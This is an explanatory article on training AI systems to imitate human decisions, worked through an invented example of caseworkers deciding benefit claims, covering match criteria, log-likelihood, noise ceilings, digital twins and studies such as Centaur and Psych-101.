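# Training AI to Match Human Decisions by Comparing Both on the Same Task

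## What is compared, and how the loop works

To make an AI system decide as people do, a builder can give it a task that people have already done, compare its decisions with theirs, change the system, and repeat until the difference falls within a preset limit. In an invented example, forty caseworkers in one benefits office each decide the same 100 claims, either approving a claim or referring it to a specialist. Across all 4,000 decisions, they approve 70%. The office wants an AI system that decides claims as the caseworkers do.

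The 70% approval rate is easy to match and almost useless as a test. A system that approved 70% of claims at random, without reading them, would get the total about right but agree with a typical caseworker on only 58 claims in 100 (0.7 × 0.7 for shared approvals, plus 0.3 × 0.3 for shared referrals). Decisions therefore have to be compared claim by claim. The AI system in training is the *imitator*, and the recorded human decisions are the *reference data*. The *comparison loop* is the cycle of simulating decisions, measuring how far they fall from the reference data, changing the imitator and repeating.

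### The six steps

1. Fix the task. The builder writes down what the decider sees, what question the decider answers and which answers are open, then keeps all of it the same for people and imitator. The wording of the question matters more than one might guess. According to MIT's *Study: AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations*, people who merely described what they saw labelled more objects as violations than people who judged directly whether a rule was broken. The gap ran from 8% on dress-code images to 20% on images of dogs. An office that asked its caseworkers "is a document missing?" and then trained the imitator on "would you refer this claim?" would be comparing two different tasks.

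2. Record the human decisions. Each record pairs a situation with a choice: claim 17, caseworker 8, refer. The choice goes in even if it was a mistake, because the target is what people do. In *HumanDec* (2026), a study of people's choices about images, models trained on human choices gave better probabilities for new human choices than models trained on the correct answers. That held in all 36 configurations, clearly so in 32. On plain accuracy the correct-answer models were more often ahead, so the gain lay in the probabilities, including those for the particular mistakes people make. People may also have known something that the record lacks, a difficulty that Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, treats at length. A phone call with the claimant would be a case of it.

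3. Simulate. The imitator decides the same claims from the same files, without access to the human answers. Usually it produces a probability for each option, say 0.8 for approve and 0.2 for refer. The builder can compare those probabilities with what people chose, or draw actual decisions from them, as if from a loaded coin, and compare those.

4. Measure the difference. This takes a *match criterion*: a measure of difference and the largest difference allowed, both fixed before anyone sees the result. The office might require that the imitator's approval rate on each claim lie, on average, within five percentage points of the caseworkers' rate. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, a textbook, likewise defines imitation relative to a similarity measure that the builder picks in advance. Somebody who picks it afterwards can nearly always find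 one on which the system looks close.

5. Change the imitator. Most often this means adjusting its numerical parameters so that the choices people made become more probable. The builder can also add data, rewrite the instructions that the model receives, or start from another model.

6. Stop or repeat. If the difference is within the limit, the builder stops and runs a final test on decisions that played no part in the loop. If not, the work goes back to step 3, or to step 2 when the records turn out to be the problem.

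These methods predate language models. Psychologists fitted formulas to experts' judgements decades ago, and people who simulate traffic or epidemics similarly adjust their models repeatedly until the output resembles real measurements. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau trained a neural network, ALVINN, to steer a vehicle from camera images by imitating human drivers. In a later method, DAgger, an expert says what to do in the situations the learner gets into.

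### Policies, data and overfitting

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in a situation. Santana writes the probability of action a in situation s as π(a | s). *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) treats people as policies too, so the person and the AI imitator can be described in the same form. A caseworker has some probability of approving claim 17, but one decision shows only which action they took that day. The simplest way to train the imitator's policy is *behavioural cloning*, which is ordinary supervised learning in which the system learns to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation.

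Builders divide the reference data into three parts. *Training data* are the decisions the imitator learns from. Builders use *validation data* to compare versions and decide when to stop. They leave *test data*, also known as *held-out data*, unused until the end. The office might use 28 caseworkers for training, six for validation and six for the test. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, split people in much the same way on a far larger scale. They trained a language model, which they named Centaur, on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. For one of their tests they held back 10% of the participants. Splitting by people can show whether the match extends to new people, but not whether it extends to new claims, since all 100 claims already appear in training. To test that, the office would have to hold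 back claims as well.

The data is partitioned to guard against *overfitting*, in which the imitator fits features peculiar to the data at hand and then fails to match decisions on new data. Suppose three of the 28 caseworkers in the training set happen to refer every handwritten claim. An imitator can learn this pattern and score well on those 28, but make errors on everyone else.

Having few human decisions per item makes this worse. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to simulate how people decide after reading a text and an explanation of it, using an average of 3.9 human decisions for each such pair. If 70% of all people would say yes to an item, four people will all say yes about one time in four, and a flexible enough model will learn that the item always gets a yes. Because retraining a whole language model on so little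 data seemed too risky, the paper leaves the language model unchanged, trains five small networks on its internal representations, and averages their predictions.

The usual score, in training and in testing, is the *negative log-likelihood*: the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the imitator gave to what the person chose. Lower is better. Santana derives it by asking how probable the recorded choices would be if the imitator's policy had produced them. For independent decisions the answer is a product of probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the minus sign turns something to maximise into something to minimise. Here are three decisions by one caseworker:

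| Claim | Caseworker's choice | Probability the imitator gave to that choice | Minus its natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| 2 | approve | 0.6 | 0.511 |
| 3 | refer | 0.2 | 1.609 |

The sum is 2.225 and the average is 0.742. A coin flip, which gives every answer 0.5, would average 0.693, so the imitator does worse than chance here, even though it favored the caseworker's answer on two of the three claims. Its average is this high because it was confident and wrong on claim 3. If it had given "refer" 0.4 instead of 0.2, the average would have been 0.511.

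An imitator that gives approval a probability of 0.7 on every claim scores 0.611 over the full 4,000 decisions. The office should use this as a baseline, because a version that doesn't score lower has gained little from reading the claims. Scores are comparable only within the same set of tasks. For example, Binz and colleagues report 0.44 for Centaur on held-out participants, compared with 0.58 for the same language model before it trained on human choices.

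### Copying, inferring a goal, and learning from ratings

*Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates the reward behind people's decisions, rather than copying the decisions as behavioural cloning does. The reward is a numerical score of outcomes that would explain why people chose as they did. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a procedure in which the builder alternates between improving the estimate of the reward and adjusting the policy to earn as much of that reward as possible. This is attractive because a goal may carry over to situations nobody recorded.

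However, several rewards can explain the same behaviour. Caseworkers who refer doubtful claims may want to prevent fraud, or they may want to avoid blame, and these motives would lead to different decisions on a doubtful claim that nobody will ever audit. A system that maximises a reward will also tend to leave out people's slips and inconsistencies, which is a defect if the goal is to reproduce what they do.

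A bidding experiment in which the reward was known, and didn't have to be inferred, gives some idea of how far a reward can pull a system away from ordinary human play. *Descriptions of artificial opponents shape human competitive behaviour* (2026) built two agents from the same set of human decisions. AI-Imitate cloned typical play, while AI-Optimal gave more weight to decisions that led to above-average earnings. Over 30 rounds against people, AI-Optimal earned 171 points on average and AI-Imitate lost 12. The medians were much closer, at −85 and −102 respectively, so a minority of very profitable games probably accounts for most of the gap. AI-Imitate is the better choice for someone who wants to know how people bid, even though it lost points.

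When an AI is trained on ratings, people score its answers or pick the better of two, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. One practical advantage, according to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), is that non-experts can often provide feedback, whereas data for imitation must come from people who are expert at the task. But ratings measure approval, and a supervisor might approve a decision that none of the 40 caseworkers would have made. An imitator with excellent ratings may therefore still be a poor match.

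### Whose decisions

"Decide as they do" is ambiguous when "they" are 40 people who disagree. The office could want the AI to match caseworker 8 in particular. Then the reference data are caseworker 8's 100 decisions, and the other 39 people's decisions serve at most as background. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) lists models of individual chess players and Supreme Court justices among existing systems of this sort. A simulation built from one person's interviews and past answers is often called a "digital twin".

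Evidence on twins is mixed. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites twins of about 1,000 people that reproduced their survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. A newer study found that twins do not yet replicate the views of the individuals behind them (covered for Science News by Gupta, 2026, in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*).

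The average caseworker is a different target. Suppose 28 of the 40 caseworkers approve claim 17. If "average" means the most common answer, an AI that imitates the average caseworker always approves claim 17 and every other claim with a majority in favour, though possibly no one in the office sides with the majority on every claim.

To match the spread of the population, 40 simulated caseworkers should produce something like 28 approvals and 12 referrals on claim 17. But matching the split on each claim can still miss consistent differences between caseworkers. Suppose some caseworkers are lenient and approve 90% of claims while others approve 50%. An imitator that drew every decision separately, with the right probability for each claim, would get each split about right. But nearly all of its simulated caseworkers would approve between 60% and 80% of claims, and none would be consistently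 strict.

Binz and colleagues looked for this kind of variety in a task that people learn in distinct styles, and Centaur's simulated runs included both pure styles and mixtures. Survey simulations have done worse. The Pew Research Center study *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to give some answers almost unanimously.

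### What a match is for

The right target depends on the use. Many researchers want a model that can stand in for people. Hullman and colleagues describe a common approach in which researchers collect answers from people and the model on the same items, show that they agree well enough, then run the model alone on related items that no person has answered. Companies want stand-ins too. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that the start-up raised the money at a $2 billion valuation to build AI twins that firms survey in place of real market research. Work of this kind usually needs to match the spread of people's answers, since one averaged respondent cannot show who disagrees with whom.

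Other people want a system that behaves acceptably because it behaves like a person. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Imitation-based agent*, describes an AI that does what a reference human would do, as nearly as it can, and credits the idea to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend a version of it in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) objects that developers train systems on almost all written text rather than on a single human, so human limits may not carry over. For this use, rare decisions matter more than the average. An imitator has failed if it matches the caseworkers on 99 claims but does something no caseworker would ever do on the hundredth.

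A delegate acts for one particular person. For example, when caseworker 8 goes on leave, the imitator decides claims in caseworker 8's name. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained language models at Google DeepMind for a similar role. In their setting, three to five people write opinions on a political question, a mediating model drafts a consensus statement, each person criticises the draft, and the mediator revises it. The delegate writes in one person's place.

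The training maximised the likelihood of what that person had written, much as in behavioural cloning, but Jarrett and colleagues argue that matching responses one by one is a poor test of a delegate. It is too strict because the delegate need not reproduce phrasing that has no effect on the final statement, and too lenient because small differences in the responses can compound as the exchange goes on. By their standard, a good delegate produces outcomes that are worth as much to the participants, on average, as those the real person would have produced.

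## Collecting the human decisions

To keep the task the same for people and the AI that imitates them, a builder has to give both the same information, options, instructions and incentives, and present the cases in the same order. Few manage all of this. Incentives and order are especially hard to match, because a language model doesn't need money and doesn't get tired after dozens of cases.

### Matching the task

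Deleting every decision that used a particular option leaves a gap in the training data. Suppose the caseworkers could approve a claim, refer it, or send it back and ask for a document, and the office deletes the claims sent back because it wants a clean choice between approving and referring. The remaining data cover only decisions that a caseworker felt ready to make. The imitator will still meet the kind of claim that people sent back, but it will have little to learn from in those cases.

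A single word in the instructions can change the question. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), a study of choices between hypothetical kidney patients, asked participants who should get the kidney, not whom they would give it to. A person could answer those two questions differently.

Incentives are harder to copy. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had people play five economic games, such as dividing $5 with another participant. One game, chosen at random, determined a real cash bonus. AI imitators of the same people predicted their choices no better than guessing the group's average every time, and they leaned towards whatever earned the most. This could be because the model misjudged how generous people are, rather than because it had no real money at stake. Similarly, if caseworkers at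 the benefits office are normally reprimanded for a wrong approval, they may have been more lenient if they knew that the 100 claims were an exercise.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), another kidney study, shuffled the order of the cases, the order of each patient's features, and which patient appeared on the left. Shuffling spreads the effects of order over all the cases but doesn't remove them. A builder who also records the order can check for these effects later.

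Some mismatches between the human and model tasks are harmless. Park and colleagues' participants answered a survey of 177 questions, while the main language model answered at most four at a time. A smaller model that the researchers had trained on the survey was about as accurate with blocks of thirty questions (75.2%) as with blocks of five (75.6%).

### Information that only one side had

Suppose a group of claims have files that look alike, but half of the claimants phoned to explain a gap in their papers and nobody logged the calls. The caseworkers approve 95% of the claims with a call and 25% of the others.

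The imitator sees identical files with an approval rate of 60%, so its best option is to give every claim a probability of 0.6. If it has to pick one answer, it will always approve and will be right 60% of the time. A colleague who knew about the calls could be right 85% of the time. More data of the same kind won't close that gap. Checking the totals won't reveal it either, because decisions drawn from the imitator's probabilities will still include 60% approvals, many of them on the wrong claims.

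The problem gets worse if something in the file correlates with the missing fact. Claimants who live near the office may phone less often because they drop in. The imitator would then learn to treat claimants more kindly for living far away, which no caseworker did.

Most imitation methods assume that the learner sees everything the expert used. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, point out that both behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning rely on this assumption, and they give a test for whether imitation is possible without it. The builder draws a diagram of what influences what, including unrecorded factors. The test then uses the diagram and the kind of data available to determine whether the imitator can match the expert's performance. When the diagram alone isn't enough, the values in the recorded behaviour sometimes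 are. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the question to tasks that involve a sequence of actions, using the example of a driver who can hear car horns and an imitator that learns only from visual data.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates facts that the expert knew but the record lacks from noise that affects both the situation and the action without the expert seeing it. This distinction is useful in practice because the office can collect only the first kind, by logging phone calls or asking caseworkers what they relied on that wasn't in the file. The office could also ban calls during the study so that everyone decides from the file alone. The caseworkers and the AI would then have exactly the same information, but the decisions would differ somewhat from those the office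 normally makes.

The opposite mistake is to give the imitator information the caseworker didn't have. If the office exports its files a month after the decisions, some will contain the approval letter. An imitator trained on them will score well on the exported files but fail on new claims, which have no letter yet. A later fraud finding in the file is a subtler problem, because the imitator will learn to refer claims that turned out to be fraudulent, which may be better decisions than the caseworkers made but won't match them.

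Park and colleagues used a survey to test imitators that worked from interviews. An interview question that nearly repeated a survey question would have revealed the answer, so they screened all 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions with a language model, checked the results by hand, and dropped 27 survey questions. One of the dropped questions asked whether the respondent's mother had worked for pay for at least a year, which the interviewer had also asked. With all 177 questions included, the imitators' accuracy would have been 72.4% instead of 69.4%.

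### Asking the same person twice

One round of decisions can't show whether caseworkers consistently disagree with each other or whether each caseworker's own decision varies. If 28 of 40 caseworkers approve claim 17 and the other 12 refer it, those 28 might approve it every time and the other 12 never. Or each of the 40 might approve it with probability 0.7.

A second round of decisions can distinguish the two offices. If the caseworkers decide claim 17 again two weeks later, those in the first office repeat their decision 100% of the time and those in the second only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). An imitator that knows which caseworker it stands in for could therefore be right every time in the first office, but at most 70% of the time on average in the second.

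People are much more consistent on some cases than on others. Keswani and colleagues described each kidney patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and drinks per day before diagnosis. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six cases appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three of the five sessions, so each person answered each repeated case between six and ten times. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features favoured each patient equally.

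Those percentages are lower than the rate at which two answers from the same person disagree. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give two different answers on 32% of pairs (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). But the layout changed with every showing, which may explain part of the inconsistency.

The gap between the two rounds also affects what a retest measures. Repeats within an hour mostly pick up noise, and people may remember what they chose, while repeats weeks apart also pick up any real change of view. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and found that the models agreed slightly less as the sessions grew further apart (a correlation of −0.12). Some people seemed to settle on fewer features over time. Others kept changing how they weighted the features, and a model trained on one session's choices usually got worse at predicting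 their later ones.

Unsteady people are also harder to imitate. With a separate neural network for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unsteady on both measures than for the group that was steady on both. With one language model trained on everyone's choices, the difference was 5 points, but that model did worse than the separate networks for every group. All these participants were laypeople making hypothetical choices over at most two weeks, so doctors who allocate real kidneys could well be steadier, or change in other ways.

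The office should therefore repeat hard claims as well as easy ones. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, which had fewer than 50 participants in each of its studies, repeated three cases on which the researchers expected near-agreement and three on which they expected people to disagree. If it had repeated only the easy cases, people would probably have looked more consistent than they are.

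### What "85% as accurate" means

Park and colleagues' digital twins matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they retook the survey, so the figure makes sense only alongside the retest results.

An AI interviewer talked by voice with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. It followed a script that other researchers had written for the American Voices Project, so that the questions wouldn't favour the later tests. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, played the economic games and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. A language model imitated each participant by using their interview transcript to predict their first set of answers.

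The 85% is the share of survey answers the imitator got right, divided by the share people repeated two weeks later. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025) gives this explanation, and *Identity from the Outside* (2026) cites the figure but warns that it isn't a raw agreement rate.

The current version of the study uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and the 150 questions left after screening. Imitators built from interviews get 69.4% of answers right, while people repeat 79.5% of their own answers. The ratio of the first figure to the second, which the researchers call *normalised accuracy*, is now 0.88. When the model also sees the person's answers to other survey questions, accuracy rises to 72.8% and the ratio to 0.92.

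These ratios flatter the imitator. Picking the most common answer to every question, with no knowledge of the individual at all, is right 59.3% of the time. Divided by 79.5%, that is already 75%. So the interviews are worth about ten points of raw accuracy over knowing nothing about the person, which is a real gain but a less startling one than "85%" suggests. (Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, the start-up that sells AI twins of consumers. They had collected the data before founding it.)

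Interviews for such a study can probably be shorter. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

### Why self-agreement is not the noise ceiling

The maximum score for any imitator is the *noise ceiling*, the best prediction any model could achieve given that people do not always decide the same way twice. This ceiling is usually higher than a figure like 79.5%.

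Suppose caseworker 8 approves a certain claim with probability p each time, independently of their earlier decisions. Their self-agreement, the probability that two of their decisions match, is p² + (1 − p)², where p² is the probability of two approvals and (1 − p)² of two referrals. A model given p is most accurate if it always predicts the more likely decision, and it is then right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger.

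| Probability of approval, p | Self-agreement | Best possible prediction | Best prediction ÷ self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 115% |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 121% |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 118% |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 110% |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

The model does better than the caseworker's own second try because it approves the claim every time. At p = 0.9, the caseworker refers the claim one time in ten, and those referrals poorly predict their other decisions. An imitator can therefore legitimately reach a normalised accuracy above 100%, and one that reaches exactly 100% may still have room to improve.

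The ratio can give odd results, as it does for personality in Park and colleagues' study. The imitators' predictions correlated 0.86 with people's trait scores, and people's own retest correlated 0.95. Dividing the first average by the second gives 0.91, but the reported normalised value is 1.00. The difference presumably comes from computing each person's ratio before averaging, so that people with very low retest correlations raise the average.

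For one person and one two-way choice, a builder can calculate the ceiling from self-agreement. If self-agreement is A, the ceiling is the probability of the person's likelier answer, (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2. An average over many people and questions gives only a range. On the 52 yes/no questions in Park and colleagues' survey, people repeated 88.4% of their answers. The ceiling would be 93.8% if everyone were equally unsteady on every question, and 88.4% if people were certain about most questions and flipped a coin on the rest. The imitators built from interviews and survey answers scored 83.8%, so they fell short by between 5 and 10 points.

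This assumes that the two answers are independent and that p stays the same. If people remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, self-agreement can exceed the ceiling. If they change their minds between the two answers, self-agreement comes out too low.

The same caution applies to *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether models can predict how a particular person's opinions shift. *HugAgent* gave 54 people questionnaires and chatbot interviews about healthcare, surveillance and zoning, which resulted in 1,742 test items. In 356 of them, the model infers from the interview what the person already thinks. In the other 1,386, it predicts the person's response to a new situation, such as how they would feel about surveillance cameras if the footage were kept for only two days.

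On the new situations, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 68.61% of the time, while people agreed with their own earlier answers 85.66% of the time after two weeks. Always giving the most common answer scored 58.18%, so the model closed about 38% of the gap between that baseline and people's self-agreement. On existing opinions, the best system came closer to self-agreement, scoring 77.56% against 84.84%. Newer models may do better.

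The self-agreement figure is reported to two decimals, but it comes from only 13 people and has a 95% confidence interval from about 81% to 90%. The scoring is also lenient, counting an answer as correct if it is within one step on a five-point scale or two steps on a ten-point scale. Li and colleagues treat the retest as an upper bound, but under this scoring a model could score higher. If someone answers 2, 3 or 4 on a five-point scale with equal probability, a model that always predicts 3 scores 100%, while the person's own two answers fall within one step of each other only 78% of the time.

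An imitator that doesn't know whose decision it is predicting has a different ceiling. On claim 17 it can't beat 70%, however consistent each caseworker is, because 12 of the 40 disagree with the majority. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) estimated lower and upper bounds on this kind of ceiling without asking anyone to answer twice. Ten people saw the same pairs of sentences and picked one from each pair. For the lower bound, the researchers predicted each person's choice from the majority of the other nine. For the upper bound, they also counted the person's own vote, which gives the highest accuracy attainable on that sample.

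So the builder has to decide what the imitator should capture before estimating a ceiling. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) makes the same point about models of brain activity: if the goal is to capture only what most people's brains have in common, the true ceiling is lower than if individual responses count too. It also finds that common estimators tend to put the ceiling too low, which makes a model look closer to perfect than it is.

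### More people, more cases or more repeats

Caseworkers' time is limited, so every repeated claim costs a new one. The right split depends on what the office wants to estimate.

Asking new people gives a more precise estimate of the approval rate on a single claim than asking the same people again. We can treat the 40 caseworkers as a sample from a larger workforce in which each person has their own probability p of approving the claim. If n people each decide it r times, the variance of the estimated approval rate is B/n + W/(nr), where B is the variance of p between people and W is the average of p(1 − p), the noise within each person. Adding people reduces both terms, while adding repeats reduces only the second.

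With an approval rate of 70%, B and W add up to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. One round of decisions can't show how that total divides, but a retest can, because W equals half of one minus the average self-agreement. If caseworkers agree with themselves 82% of the time on claim 17, W is 0.09 and B is 0.12. That gives:

| Who decides claim 17 | Decisions | Standard error of the approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 caseworkers, once each | 40 | 7.2 points |
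| 40 caseworkers, twice each | 80 | 6.4 points |
| 80 caseworkers, once each | 80 | 5.1 points |

Data from more people also helps an imitator learn what people in general do, with diminishing returns. Park and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model to predict each survey answer from a person's other answers. It scored 57.6% when trained on 25 other people's answers to the question, 69.8% with 200 and 72.6% with about 840. A larger sample may still not resemble the people the imitator is meant to represent.

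An imitator of one individual needs more cases from that person. Ten claims can't show how caseworker 8 weighs income against missing documents, let alone a dozen other features, and they leave no unseen claims for testing. Varied cases are better than near-duplicates, and Keswani and colleagues drew the features of their non-repeated patients at random.

Only repeated cases can separate a person's noise from disagreement between people. A modest number is enough if the office wants only the average noise. Keswani and colleagues used 12 of the 60 comparisons in each session for repeated cases. Estimating p precisely for one caseworker on one claim is much harder. If p is 0.7, even ten independent repeats leave a standard error of 14 percentage points, and by then the caseworker would surely recognise the claim.

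A sensible plan would be for all 40 caseworkers in the office to decide the 100 claims once. Two weeks later, they would decide 20 of those claims again, including some hard ones, mixed into a batch of new claims. This adds 800 repeated decisions to the original 4,000. It also avoids relying on a few volunteers for the retest, as *HugAgent* had to. In that study, 18 of the 54 participants came back, and only 13 of them passed a check that their personal details still matched.

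## Training the first version of the imitator

Once the office has recorded its caseworkers' decisions, it can train a first imitator by behavioural cloning, which minimises the negative log-likelihood. For N recorded decisions, with action aᵢ in situation sᵢ, the quantity to minimise is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where θ stands for the imitator's adjustable parameters.

### Why the probabilities move towards human frequencies

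Of the 40 caseworkers, 28 approved claim 17. Suppose for simplicity that all 40 decisions are in the training data. If the imitator gives approval a probability of p, its average loss on this claim is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). The loss is lowest where its slope, −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), is zero, which happens only at p = 0.7, the share of caseworkers who approved.

| Probability of approval, p | Average loss on claim 17 |
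|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

In each of the last three rows, an imitator that always picks its more likely answer would approve the claim and agree with 28 of the 40 caseworkers. Its accuracy is therefore the same whether it gives approval a probability of 0.7 or 0.99, but its loss is different.

The same holds with more than two options. The average loss is the sum of the entropy of the human choices, which measures how much they vary, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the imitator's probabilities are from the human frequencies. Training can't change the entropy. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the probabilities equal the frequencies.

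A network computes a score z for approval and converts it into a probability p. The slope of the loss with respect to z is p − 0.7, so training lowers the score if p is 0.9 and raises it if p is 0.5.

These are the frequencies in the training data, however, and not those of caseworkers in general, so the risk of overfitting remains.

### Centaur as a worked recipe

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur with this objective, and others have since reused much of their method. Their dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments on gambling, memory, learning, planning and other topics.

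The researchers first turned the experiments into text, leaving out any that would have lost much of their information. Each participant became one document containing the instructions, what the participant saw, each choice and any feedback, in order. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) includes such a transcript from Psych-201, the successor to Psych-101. The participant has to press one key for real English words and another for invented ones. The participant correctly rejects "bunkpunk" but then also rejects "seaplane", a mistake that stays in the transcript and that the model has to predict.

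Because the transcript includes earlier choices, the model predicts a person's thirty-first choice from the previous thirty as well as from the task. In the benefits office, it could predict more referrals from caseworker 8 if that caseworker's decisions so far have been strict. An imitator that is given one claim at a time cannot do this. But the whole session has to fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Centaur's limit was about 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a hundred claims would fit only if each file averaged less than about 330 tokens, or roughly 250 words.

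The loss includes only the human responses. Psych-101 has about 24 tokens for every choice, so without this restriction the model would mostly learn to predict instructions and stimuli.

Centaur started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers left those parameters unchanged and added small trainable *adapters*. Where a layer of the original model multiplies its input X by a large matrix W, the adapted layer computes

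Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

L₁ is tall and narrow, L₂ is short and wide, and α scales what they add to W. The shared inner dimension of L₁ and L₂ is the *rank*, which was 8 for Centaur. An 8,000 by 8,000 W would contain 64 million numbers, while the two adapter matrices together would contain 128,000. Across the whole model, the adapters had about 105 million parameters, or 0.15% of Llama's total. Training so few parameters saves memory and limits how much the model can change.

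Training took about five days on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. The model went through the data once, because longer training led to overfitting. Oh and Gobet (2026) report in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* that the published training script specifies five passes, and they suggest that the original researchers kept an early saved version. Anyone repeating the training should save versions along the way and use validation data to choose between them.

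On the 10% of participants held out for testing, the scores were:

| Model | Negative log-likelihood | Typical probability given to the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Specialised cognitive models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama before this training | 0.58 | 56% |

(The last column is e raised to minus the score, which is a geometric mean.)

The specialised models are formulas that psychologists designed for particular kinds of task, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. Some of its lead may come from adapting to individuals. Each formula used a single set of parameters for all participants, so it couldn't predict more cautious choices for a cautious person, while Centaur could adjust its predictions using that person's earlier choices. Researchers also dispute how much of Centaur's accuracy comes from reading the task and how much from patterns in the choices.

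### Which model to start from

Llama 3.1 70B is a *base model*, trained only to predict text. The chatbots most people use have gone through *post-training*, which turns a base model into a helpful assistant. A base model is often a better starting point for predicting people, even though a chatbot follows instructions and usually reasons better.

Binz and colleagues used Psych-201, which contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, to compare base models from three families (Qwen, Llama and Olmo) with their post-trained versions. Post-training made the models worse at predicting people in almost every comparison. The average decline, measured by Cohen's d (a difference between averages divided by the standard deviation), was 0.11 for instruction-following models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that also process images.

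These effects are small, but they have grown. Among Qwen's instruction-following models, the gap rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models got better at predicting people.

Post-training may make a model overconfident, but it must also change which answers the model favours, because accuracy fell too and overconfidence alone wouldn't lower it. The damage was greatest in language and reasoning tasks. Reasoning training rewards correct answers, and people often give wrong ones.

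*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) reports a larger effect, but also cases where it reverses. The study compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predicted 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated games. The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In one-round games, however, the post-trained model was the better predictor about four times as often as the base model, and in choices between two lotteries about twice as often. Post-trained models also predicted better in the first round of the longer games.

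Shapira and colleagues' explanation is that post-training pulls a model towards how people ought to behave. The model then matches people's behaviour well in simple choices, where they often act roughly as they ought to, but badly once players start to retaliate, bluff or build trust.

The lottery result is hard to reconcile with Psych-201, where post-training did harm in every domain. Differences in the measures may explain part of this. Shapira and colleagues used correlation, which, unlike negative log-likelihood, doesn't penalise a model for probabilities that are all too extreme, as long as they rise and fall with the human ones.

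Deciding a single benefit claim is more like a one-round game than a long negotiation, so the office shouldn't assume that a base model will perform better. It can score both versions on the six validation caseworkers.

The choice of starting model also matters less than training on human decisions. On experiments outside its training data, Centaur predicted people's choices better than its base model did, with an average effect size (d) of 0.28. Centaur's training is itself a kind of post-training, so the important distinction is whether post-training rewards helpful answers or the answers people give.

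### How large a model, and how much data

Oh and Gobet repeated Centaur's training method on fourteen smaller base models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters. Model size hardly mattered on familiar experiments. Training on human choices improved a 0.6-billion-parameter model's average score over 38 tasks from 0.731 to 0.528, where lower is better. Using a model 23 times as large improved the score by only another 0.019.

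Larger adapters could also make up for a smaller model. With rank-4 adapters, a model needed 8 billion parameters to match Centaur on new participants, but with rank-32 adapters, 0.6 billion was enough. Oh and Gobet reran Centaur themselves to keep the software the same. At rank 16, the 0.6-billion-parameter model trained in four hours on one A100.

Model size mattered a great deal on 18 unfamiliar experiments from Psych-201. Eight models whose scores on familiar tasks were within 0.03 of each other ranged from 0.79 to 1.03 on these experiments, and the largest in each family did best. Only three of the fourteen trained models beat a 14-billion-parameter base model that had never been trained on human choices, though all fourteen had beaten it on familiar tasks.

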